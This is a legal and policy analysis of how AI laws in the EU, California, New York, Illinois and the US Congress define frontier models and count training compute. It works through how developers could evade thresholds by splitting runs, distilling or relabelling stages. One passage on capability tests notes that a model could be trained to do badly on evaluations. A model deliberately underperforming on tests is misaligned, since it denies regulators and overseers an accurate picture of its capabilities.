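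Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The lower threshold, aimed at biological risk, would have covered specialised biology models that need far less computation than a chatbot. A developer could have tried to escape it by adding enough ordinary text to the training data that it was no longer primarily biological.

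### Training cost

A cost test is easy for legislators to understand, and it protects small firms directly. The final version of SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at $100 million, "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Using market prices prevents a company that owns its data centres from reporting a low internal price. However, the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, and cloud prices vary with chip type and contract length. An auditor could compare the assessment with published prices but might not find a single right answer.

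The test also counted only compute, so it would have understated the spending of a developer that invested heavily in staff or data to reduce the computation it needed.

New York adopted a cost test and then dropped it. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's SB 53. It has no cost test and no reference to distillation.

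### Capability

Testing what a model can do measures its risk more directly than counting operations or dollars. Executive Order 14110 had a broad definition based on capability alongside its compute threshold. It covered large, general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, and models that someone could easily modify to perform well at them. The definition applied even when the developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses, so a developer could not have escaped it by training its model to refuse the relevant questions.

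Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard keeps up with the technology without an amendment. But a developer may not know how its model compares if competitors keep their best models private, and a dangerous model could drop out of the category because newer models overtook it.

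Nobody can measure capability until a model is at least partly trained, so a developer can't be sure in advance whether the law will apply. Test results also depend on the tester's skill and effort. A developer that wants to stay out of scope can test carelessly, choose tasks at which its model is weak, or train the model to do badly on the tests. Outside testers can catch some of this, but only if the law gives them access to the model, preferably without its safeguards.

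### The developer's revenue and spending

Revenue is one of the easiest measures to verify because auditors already check it every year. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold was $100 million until late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company that grows from $50 million to $5 billion in revenue within a calendar year stays in the lighter tier until the next January.

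Revenue, though, is a poor measure of what a company does with AI. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the compute used in the model's original training counted towards the total, the company might become a large frontier developer under SB 53.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that used the same $500 million revenue test as the states, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Their July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), instead defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would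 probably exclude a hotel-booking company that fine-tunes a model, but could include a young laboratory with modest sales.

The bill counts spending "without regard to" whether the company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years in its accounts, so a company can't shrink its total by changing its accounting method. A draft statute by Ball, a policy writer, is narrower. It counts only spending that is recognised under standard US accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, and it excludes general overhead. Auditors could apply this test to existing accounts, but a company could argue that a shared data centre or research team mainly serves some other purpose.

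Companies can also evade a size test by splitting up, so these laws add affiliates' figures to the company's own. California, New York and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all cover companies under common control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act describes only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the simplest arrangement. A court might treat the omission as a drafting error, but restoring "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

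Common control doesn't cover independent firms that cooperate. New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Two separately owned firms that plan to build a model together could therefore count as one developer.

### Type of use and lists of names

The AI Act's high-risk category depends mainly on use. A system that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if its model is tiny. An inspector can check the use from product documents and customers' behaviour, but usually only once the product is on sale. A use test therefore comes too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the theft of a model's weights. Developers could also evade it by relabelling a system's purpose, as Yew and colleagues predicted for educational systems.

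How a model is used can also take its developer out of scope. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A company might place a project with a university to benefit from the exemption, but the words "to the extent" limit the exemption to the university's academic research.

A regulator can put models or developers in scope by naming them, which requires no measurement. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk and requires it to publish a list of the models in that class. The US Commerce Department restricts exports to companies named on its Entity List. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other companies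 in Southeast Asia.

A law that lists the companies or models it covers can be evaded with a new name. Because a listed company can trade through a new subsidiary, the Commerce Department adopted a rule in September 2025 extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November. The problem would be harder with a list of models, because developers release updates every few months and a name doesn't show whether an update is a new model. A drafter could extend each entry to any model made by changing the listed model's weights, but that would still miss a new model trained from scratch. A list therefore works best as an addition to a general test.

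### How the tests combine

Two laws can use the same measure and cover different models, depending on how each law combines it with other conditions. A test is necessary if the law covers nothing that fails it, and sufficient if the law covers everything that passes it. The compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 was both necessary and sufficient for general-purpose models. In SB 53 it is necessary but not quite sufficient, because the model must also be a foundation model. A weather model trained with 10²⁷ operations would fall outside SB 53 if it could only forecast the weather.

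The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but Article 52 allows the developer to argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold still qualifies if evaluations show such capabilities or the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The Commission considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls the threshold sufficient but not necessary, which is a fair summary unless the developer's argument succeeds.

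With a presumption, officials can apply a numerical threshold in ordinary cases and use their judgement in unusual ones. This takes the regulator more work, because someone has to find and evaluate the efficient models that fall below the threshold.

Whether a law joins two tests with "and" or "or" matters just as much. With "and", a developer escapes by failing either test, while with "or" it has to fail both. SB 1047 switched from one to the other in 2024, which reversed the way the bill's coverage would have changed over time.

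In the May version, a model could also qualify by matching the 2024 performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The compute needed for coverage was therefore the lower of two amounts:

- 10²⁶ operations
- the amount needed to match the 2024 performance, which falls as algorithms improve

On the nine-month estimate, this version would have covered models of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by 2027. The cost test in the final version made the compute needed for coverage the higher of two amounts:

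- 10²⁶ operations
- the amount that $100 million buys, which rises as computing gets cheaper

At a price of one dollar for every 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered. When the legislature added the cost test, a run of 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million, so the change had no immediate effect. Over time, the May version would have covered smaller and smaller models, while the final version would have covered only larger and larger ones.

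SB 53 avoids both kinds of drift by using a single number for the model, but that number stays fixed as the technology changes. Late amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to the committee analysis. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

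### The current texts

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely following the California and New York laws but adding a mandatory outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains the state's procedure for recommending updates.

| Law | Test for the model | Further test for heavier duties | Who can change the tests |
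|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 51 | General-purpose model with capabilities matching the most advanced models (presumed above 10²⁵ operations), or a Commission decision | None | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Legislature, after yearly recommendations due from January 2027 |
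| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the audit duty | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, with affiliates. Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Commerce Department, which can only raise the figures |
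| FRONTIER Act, redraft reported in November 2026 | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change |

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop further models while people play only a small part. Those duties would depend on an activity that a developer could carry out with a small or large model.

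### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers do business in the EU and in all three states.

Alder is a research laboratory funded by investors. It trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has revenue of $10 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years.

Brook found a more efficient way to train. Its general-purpose model matches the best in the world but needed only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Brook's revenue is $2 billion a year, and it has spent $3 billion on AI over three years.

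Cairn is a supermarket chain with revenue of $40 billion a year. It used 10²² operations to train a small model that only sorts job applications.

| Law | Alder | Brook | Cairn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered by the presumption of systemic risk | Covered if evaluations show its capabilities or the Commission designates it | No systemic risk, but high-risk because of its use in hiring |
| California SB 53 | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
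| New York RAISE Act | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California, with no audit | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110, compute test (revoked) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
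| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Covered while 10¹⁸ operations cost more than 50 cents | Not covered | Not covered |

When a law joins two size tests with "and", a developer can avoid the duties that depend on them by falling below either threshold, as Alder does under the FRONTIER Act. Its spending is well above the $1 billion needed to count as a large developer, but its revenue over 36 months is only $30 million, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or have it audited. A laboratory that sold nothing could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier. Alder is even less exposed under New York's law, because the civil penalties for failing to publish reports or to report incidents apply only to large frontier developers.

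Brook has one of the most capable models in the world and 200 times Alder's revenue, yet none of the American laws now in force is likely to cover it. Those laws all require a developer or model to meet a compute test, so capability and revenue alone can't bring Brook into scope. In the table, only the AI Act and the May version of SB 1047 could cover it, because both treat capability as an alternative to compute.

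Cairn is rightly outside every frontier law. The AI Act covers it because its model could harm job applicants, and that harm doesn't depend on the model's size.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Cases like Brook's are one reason to consider dropping the model test and regulating any company that spends enough on AI development. Spending counts the same whether it goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, so a company could not avoid regulation by substituting one technique for another. Companies already record their spending, and they change more slowly than their models do. Many of the duties in these laws also concern the company as a whole. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

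According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies instead to an organisation that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least one model cost it $5 million. The bill would cover Brook if one of its models cost that much. It could also cover Cairn if the supermarket spent enough, however harmless its models were.

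Critics can reply that spending measures effort, while the danger comes from the result. A small team that makes a breakthrough may spend little, and a group that downloads or steals a powerful model may spend almost nothing. Limiting the test to spending on frontier AI, as Ball's draft does, spares Cairn but requires a definition of "frontier", which the spending test was supposed to avoid. A company can also keep costs off its books. If an investor lets a developer use its data centre for free, the developer has arguably neither "paid" nor "incurred" anything under the FRONTIER Act.

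The reply is a strong argument against using spending alone, but it doesn't justify making compute a condition of every duty. A transparency report has to be about some model, so the law needs a model definition in any case. A drafter could let either high compute or high spending bring a developer under the basic duties, such as reporting incidents, and require both only for the most expensive duties. Brook would then have to report, while a small university project would meet neither test. The existing American laws use the developer's size only to add duties for companies that already meet the compute test.

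### Who may change the measure

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft report that preceded SB 53, warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. Someone therefore needs the power to change them, and the laws differ on who has that power and how much they can change.

The AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest power. Without a new law, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block a delegated act, normally within three months.

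California considered something similar in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

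SB 53 gives the department criteria for a good definition. As far as possible, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability, which is hard to know in advance and hard for outsiders to check. The department may therefore avoid the kind of test that would cover Brook.

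A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and to add reporting requirements. The power to implement a statute doesn't normally include the power to contradict it, so the office probably can't change the Act's 10²⁶ threshold, though it can recommend that the legislature do so.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If developers like Brook became common, the Under Secretary could conclude under the bill's own criteria that 10²⁶ was too high, but would have no power to lower it.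 Even reversing an earlier increase might lead to a lawsuit.

A US agency can't fill such a gap by interpretation. The Clean Air Act required permits for certain sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency extended this requirement to greenhouse gases, those thresholds would have covered huge numbers of ordinary buildings, so the agency substituted 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite clear numbers in a statute, even to make the statute workable.

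*Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, still allows Congress to give an agency express power to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within that power and gave sound reasons. Under the major questions doctrine, applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must also point to clear permission from Congress. An agency told only to protect the public from "dangerous AI" would be vulnerable to legal challenge if it used those words to license the whole industry. An agency with express power to move a compute threshold within set limits would be much safer. These rules bind federal agencies, while state courts decide for themselves how much freedom to give state agencies.

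A federal clause should say whether the agency may lower the threshold as well as raise it, whether it may add a different measure, such as capability, and which factors it must consider. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department broad freedom over such changes. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let a state agency change only the number of operations, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

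A federal threshold could also limit what states can do. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would go further by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A state might then be unable to impose such duties on Brook, however outdated the federal threshold became. The redraft reported in November would override only less strict state laws, which might leave room for a state to set a lower threshold.

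## Defining a training run so that it cannot be split or renamed

A compute threshold needs a list of what to count. Engineers can estimate the operations in any one stage of training fairly well, but a developer near the threshold can lower its total by leaving a stage out of the count or having another company run it.

### Why the total depends on the list

In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token (a fragment of text). For such a model, the estimate of training operations from the previous section is

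C ≈ 6 × P × D

for P parameters and D training tokens. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating text needs only the first two, so a model uses about 2 × P operations for each token it writes.

Suppose a developer, Elm, trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10²⁵. An earlier model wrote some of the training text, and generating this synthetic text took another 1.5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.07 × 10²⁶, which is over a threshold of 10²⁶. If either reinforcement learning or synthetic text generation is left out, the total falls below the threshold.

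Elm could argue against counting both, because generating text changes no weights. Reinforcement learning does change them, but much of its computation goes into generating answers for the algorithm to score, and generating those answers changes no weights either. The functional definition of training as "any computation that sets or changes the weights of a model" is therefore too narrow for this purpose. It prevents evasion by renaming a stage, but arguably leaves out the computation that produces the material a model learns from.

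Discarded material also matters. If the earlier model also had 200 billion parameters, it used about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations produced 37.5 trillion tokens. If Elm kept only the best tenth, a law that counted only the text it kept would add 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 9.35 × 10²⁵.

The formula doesn't work for every design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network. If Elm's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, pretraining would take about a tenth of the operations that the formula gives for all 200 billion. A statute should count the operations a developer performs and leave formulas to guidance, which an agency can update.

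### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain detailed counting rules for the AI Act. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

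The Act presumes systemic risk when the "cumulative" computation used to train a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations. As a general rule, the Commission says a developer should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples instead of a complete list because the techniques change quickly.

| Computation | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|
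| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
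| Training the larger model in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating a calculation to save memory | No |

Several of these rules already prevent relabelling. Elm couldn't exclude the first month of pretraining by calling it an experiment and then continue from the resulting weights, because the computation used to produce reused weights counts toward the total. Using less precise arithmetic wouldn't lower the total either, since the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision. But the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly with integer arithmetic might argue that those steps don't count. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 avoided that argument by referring to "integer or floating-point operations".

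The exclusion for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission included it because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from human writing. Elm knows which text it generated, but if it put its own dataset online, the wording would let it leave out 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A drafter could limit the exclusion to data generated and published by someone unconnected with the developer.

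The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, if the developer documents its assumptions. Elm could honestly estimate 8.3 × 10²⁵ within that margin when the true figure was 1.07 × 10²⁶. Such a margin is reasonable before training, when a developer has only a plan. After training, a law could require the developer to replace the estimate with a count from its hardware records.

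The guidelines use a narrower count to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The main indicator is 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. A drafter who borrows the phrase "training compute" from the guidelines therefore has to say which count it means.

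The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. But the rules on general-purpose models continued to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In August 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the July 2025 text. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever experience or technology makes that necessary.

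### California's wording

SB 53's counting rules are much shorter. They add the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the resulting total as cumulative.

Elm's reinforcement learning clearly counts under this wording. It is less clear whether generating the synthetic data does. The data was ready before pretraining began, so it isn't a later modification, and Elm would argue that preparing data is separate from a "training run", just as buying books is separate from reading them. A court could disagree because Elm generated the text only to train the model, but the statute doesn't settle the question.

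Applying each set of counting rules to a threshold of 10²⁶ gives different answers for the same model:

| Rule | Elm's total | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| SB 53, if data generation is not part of the training run | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| SB 53, if it is | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Commission's rules, with the synthetic data kept private | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Commission's rules, after Elm publishes the data | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

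Elm would be over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ on every line, so for a model of this size these differences matter less in Europe than in California, where they matter a great deal.

### Splitting the work between companies

Elm could also divide the work with Fern, a company with the same parent. Fern would generate the data, Elm would do the pretraining, and Fern would later do the reinforcement learning.

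| Stage | Company | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating data | Fern | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretraining | Elm | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | Fern | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Elm has now used 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Fern 3.5 × 10²⁵. A rule that adds stages but not companies leaves both below the threshold. A rule that adds companies but recognises only pretraining gives 7.2 × 10²⁵. The law has to add in both directions:

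total for a model = the sum, over every stage that contributed to it, of the operations that the developer and its affiliates performed

That restores the total of 1.07 × 10²⁶. The sum should be calculated per model, not per company. Otherwise a group that trained ten unrelated models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each would reach 2 × 10²⁶, although none of its models was especially large.

SB 53 has no such rule for affiliates' computing power. The Commission treats later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model, which covers a sister company that follows Elm's instructions. But Fern might claim it made its own decisions. Common control is easier to prove than instructions, because an inspector can check who owns the two companies. The best rule includes both tests, since "on behalf of" also covers a contractor that Elm doesn't own.

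Independent companies can also share a project. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but sometimes treats the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts. Drafters could borrow New York's phrase "acting in concert" and add up the work of companies that agree to build a model together. The statute should still name who has to file the report, or each company may leave the duty to the others.

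### When a modifier becomes the developer

Counting all the compute that contributed to a model can be unfair to those who only modify it. If a hospital fine-tunes a very large model for a few hours, the resulting model has a huge compute total, nearly all of it from somebody else's work. The law therefore needs separate rules for whether a model is over the threshold and who is responsible for it.

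Under the Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵. The fraction is only an indicator of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so the Commission could depart from it in an unusual case.

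The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. A fixed number would therefore cover smaller modifications of a large model than of a small one. But when the original model took a very large amount of computation, a third of that amount is also very large. Someone who used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the model in this example would stay outside the test, even though that is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. If the original had taken 10²⁷ operations, a modifier could use 3 × 10²⁶ and still stay outside it.

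Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, a modifier that didn't know the original figure would become a provider after using one-twelfth as much computation as a modifier that did. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the developer for the figure, but the test doesn't require the developer to answer.

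In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest a lower fraction, 15% of the original compute, for the related question of when fine-tuning should count towards the total. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from routine adjustments, which typically use less than 1% of the original compute. They started from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it. Because results varied by about 1%, they looked for a 2% fall in error to be confident of a real improvement. Under the formula, that requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the computation, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

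A 15% rule would count Elm's reinforcement learning, which used about 28% as much compute as pretraining. But Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Their rule measures general improvement, so it could miss a small amount of training aimed at one dangerous skill. The rule would also be unnecessary if the law counted all of a developer's own fine-tuning, as SB 53 does, and used a percentage threshold only to spare outsiders who modify the model.

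SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for anyone modifying an existing model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost above $10 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill appears to have counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already over 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, a developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10²⁵, and remained outside the bill.

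### Distillation

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The teacher then generates five trillion tokens of text, which the developer uses to train a student model with 20 billion parameters.

Training the student takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations, and generating the text takes 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²⁴. If the text stayed private, the Commission would count both amounts but not the teacher's own training. The student's total would then be 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Under SB 53, the total could be as low as 6 × 10²³.

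The teacher is still above both thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that never releases the teacher and sells only the student. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, but the Commission treats a model as being on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it supplies to others. Training the student arguably fits that description. The developer would reply that the teacher's work ended before the product existed.

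Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every student model whose teacher is over the threshold. That would stop the evasion but could also cover a small research group that trained a weak model on a chatbot's answers. They give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The original RAISE Act's $5 million minimum for distilled models would have exempted most such projects. A drafter could use a similar minimum, measured in operations, or cover a student only if the same developer also made the teacher.

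### Merged and enlarged models

A developer can combine two trained models with the same architecture by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If two models each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the Commission would count 1.2 × 10²⁶ for the merged model. SB 53 doesn't mention merging. Averaging is probably a "material modification", but the statute counts the computation used for the modification, and it is unclear whether that includes training the second model.

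The two models may share earlier training. If Elm trained a base model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned two copies with 10²⁵ each and averaged them, the correct total would be 7 × 10²⁵. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ because this counts the base model's training twice. Neither text addresses this, so a definition should state that each operation counts once.

In model expansion, a developer puts the weights of a small trained model inside a larger one and then continues training. The Commission counts the computation behind any weights that a developer starts from, so calling the two stages separate models doesn't lower the count. The developer still saves computation overall, by 20% to 76% in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected.

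### Several models working as one

A developer could train ten specialised models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. Users would see a single product, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A mixture-of-experts model works similarly, but its parts normally train together and count as one model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a large pretraining run and all later development that the same provider builds on it count as one model. If Elm pretrained one base model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 10²⁵ on each of ten specialist versions, the Commission could add these up to 1.5 × 10²⁶. If Elm instead trained the ten models from scratch, each would have its own total.

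California's definition of an AI model may cover more than its drafters expected. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines a model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Ten models and a program that connects them are arguably one such system, so they could count as a single model. A clear distinction between models and systems, like the one Sun and colleagues propose, would rule out this argument, and the law would then need a separate rule for combinations.

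Such a rule must not cover every product that contains several models. A travel website might use one company's model for conversation and another's for translation. Drafters could limit the rule to models that one developer, with its affiliates, trained to work together.

### Training that never ends

Some developers keep updating a model for years. The Commission treats a model's life as starting when its large pretraining run begins and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If Elm pretrained a model with 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 2 × 10²⁴ on an update each month, the model's total would pass 10²⁶ in the fifteenth month of updates.

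SB 53 also has no end date, but Elm could say that no single monthly update was "material", because each uses less than 3% of the original compute. A statute that keeps the word should apply it to all the updates taken together.

Under the AI Act, the Commission expects a developer to estimate its training compute before the large pretraining run begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's lifecycle. This approach suits continuous training better than a single report at the end of a run would.

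With an open-ended count, an old model that receives many small updates might pass the threshold long after better models have overtaken it. A law could let the developer ask for an exemption, as the AI Act does. If the law instead reset the count after a fixed period, developers could stay under the threshold by waiting for the reset.

### Capability from computation at inference

A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can match the effect of about 100 times more training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per answer can match the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 times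 more training.

Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's count includes this computation. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra amount into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. They acknowledge that the conversion rate varies between tasks and that the expense of such heavy use limits the developer's incentive to evade. The total would also be hard to apply in practice, because a user can often choose how long a model works on a question. The same weights would have a different total for each setting, and the developer could change the settings after release.

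According to the California Assembly, SB 1047's definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model tools or combining it with other software. The bill therefore applied to such changes in models it already covered, but the definition didn't add to a smaller model's compute. A capability test suits a smaller model changed in these ways better than a larger count of operations.

### Whether these techniques make the threshold obsolete

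Critics argue that there is little point in counting training operations because developers can now gain so much capability without them. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who wrote in 2024 that compute thresholds completely ignore many techniques that greatly improve performance. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, argued the same year that a threshold encourages developers to get under it without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

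Pistillo and Villalobos agree that the measure is imprecise, but they defend it as an easy way to select models for closer attention. They suggest lowering the threshold when a developer uses a technique that saves computation. For distillation, the threshold would fall to a tenth of its normal level, making it 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. For model expansion, it would fall to half its normal level, or a fifth to be cautious.

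These adjustments are too uncertain to write into a statute. The savings from distillation in their examples range from 60% to a factor of 50, and they point out that the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure such savings. A single factor of ten would be wrong for most individual models. Their argument that regulators could cope with lower thresholds is also weaker now. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ operations. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass that figure in the coming months.

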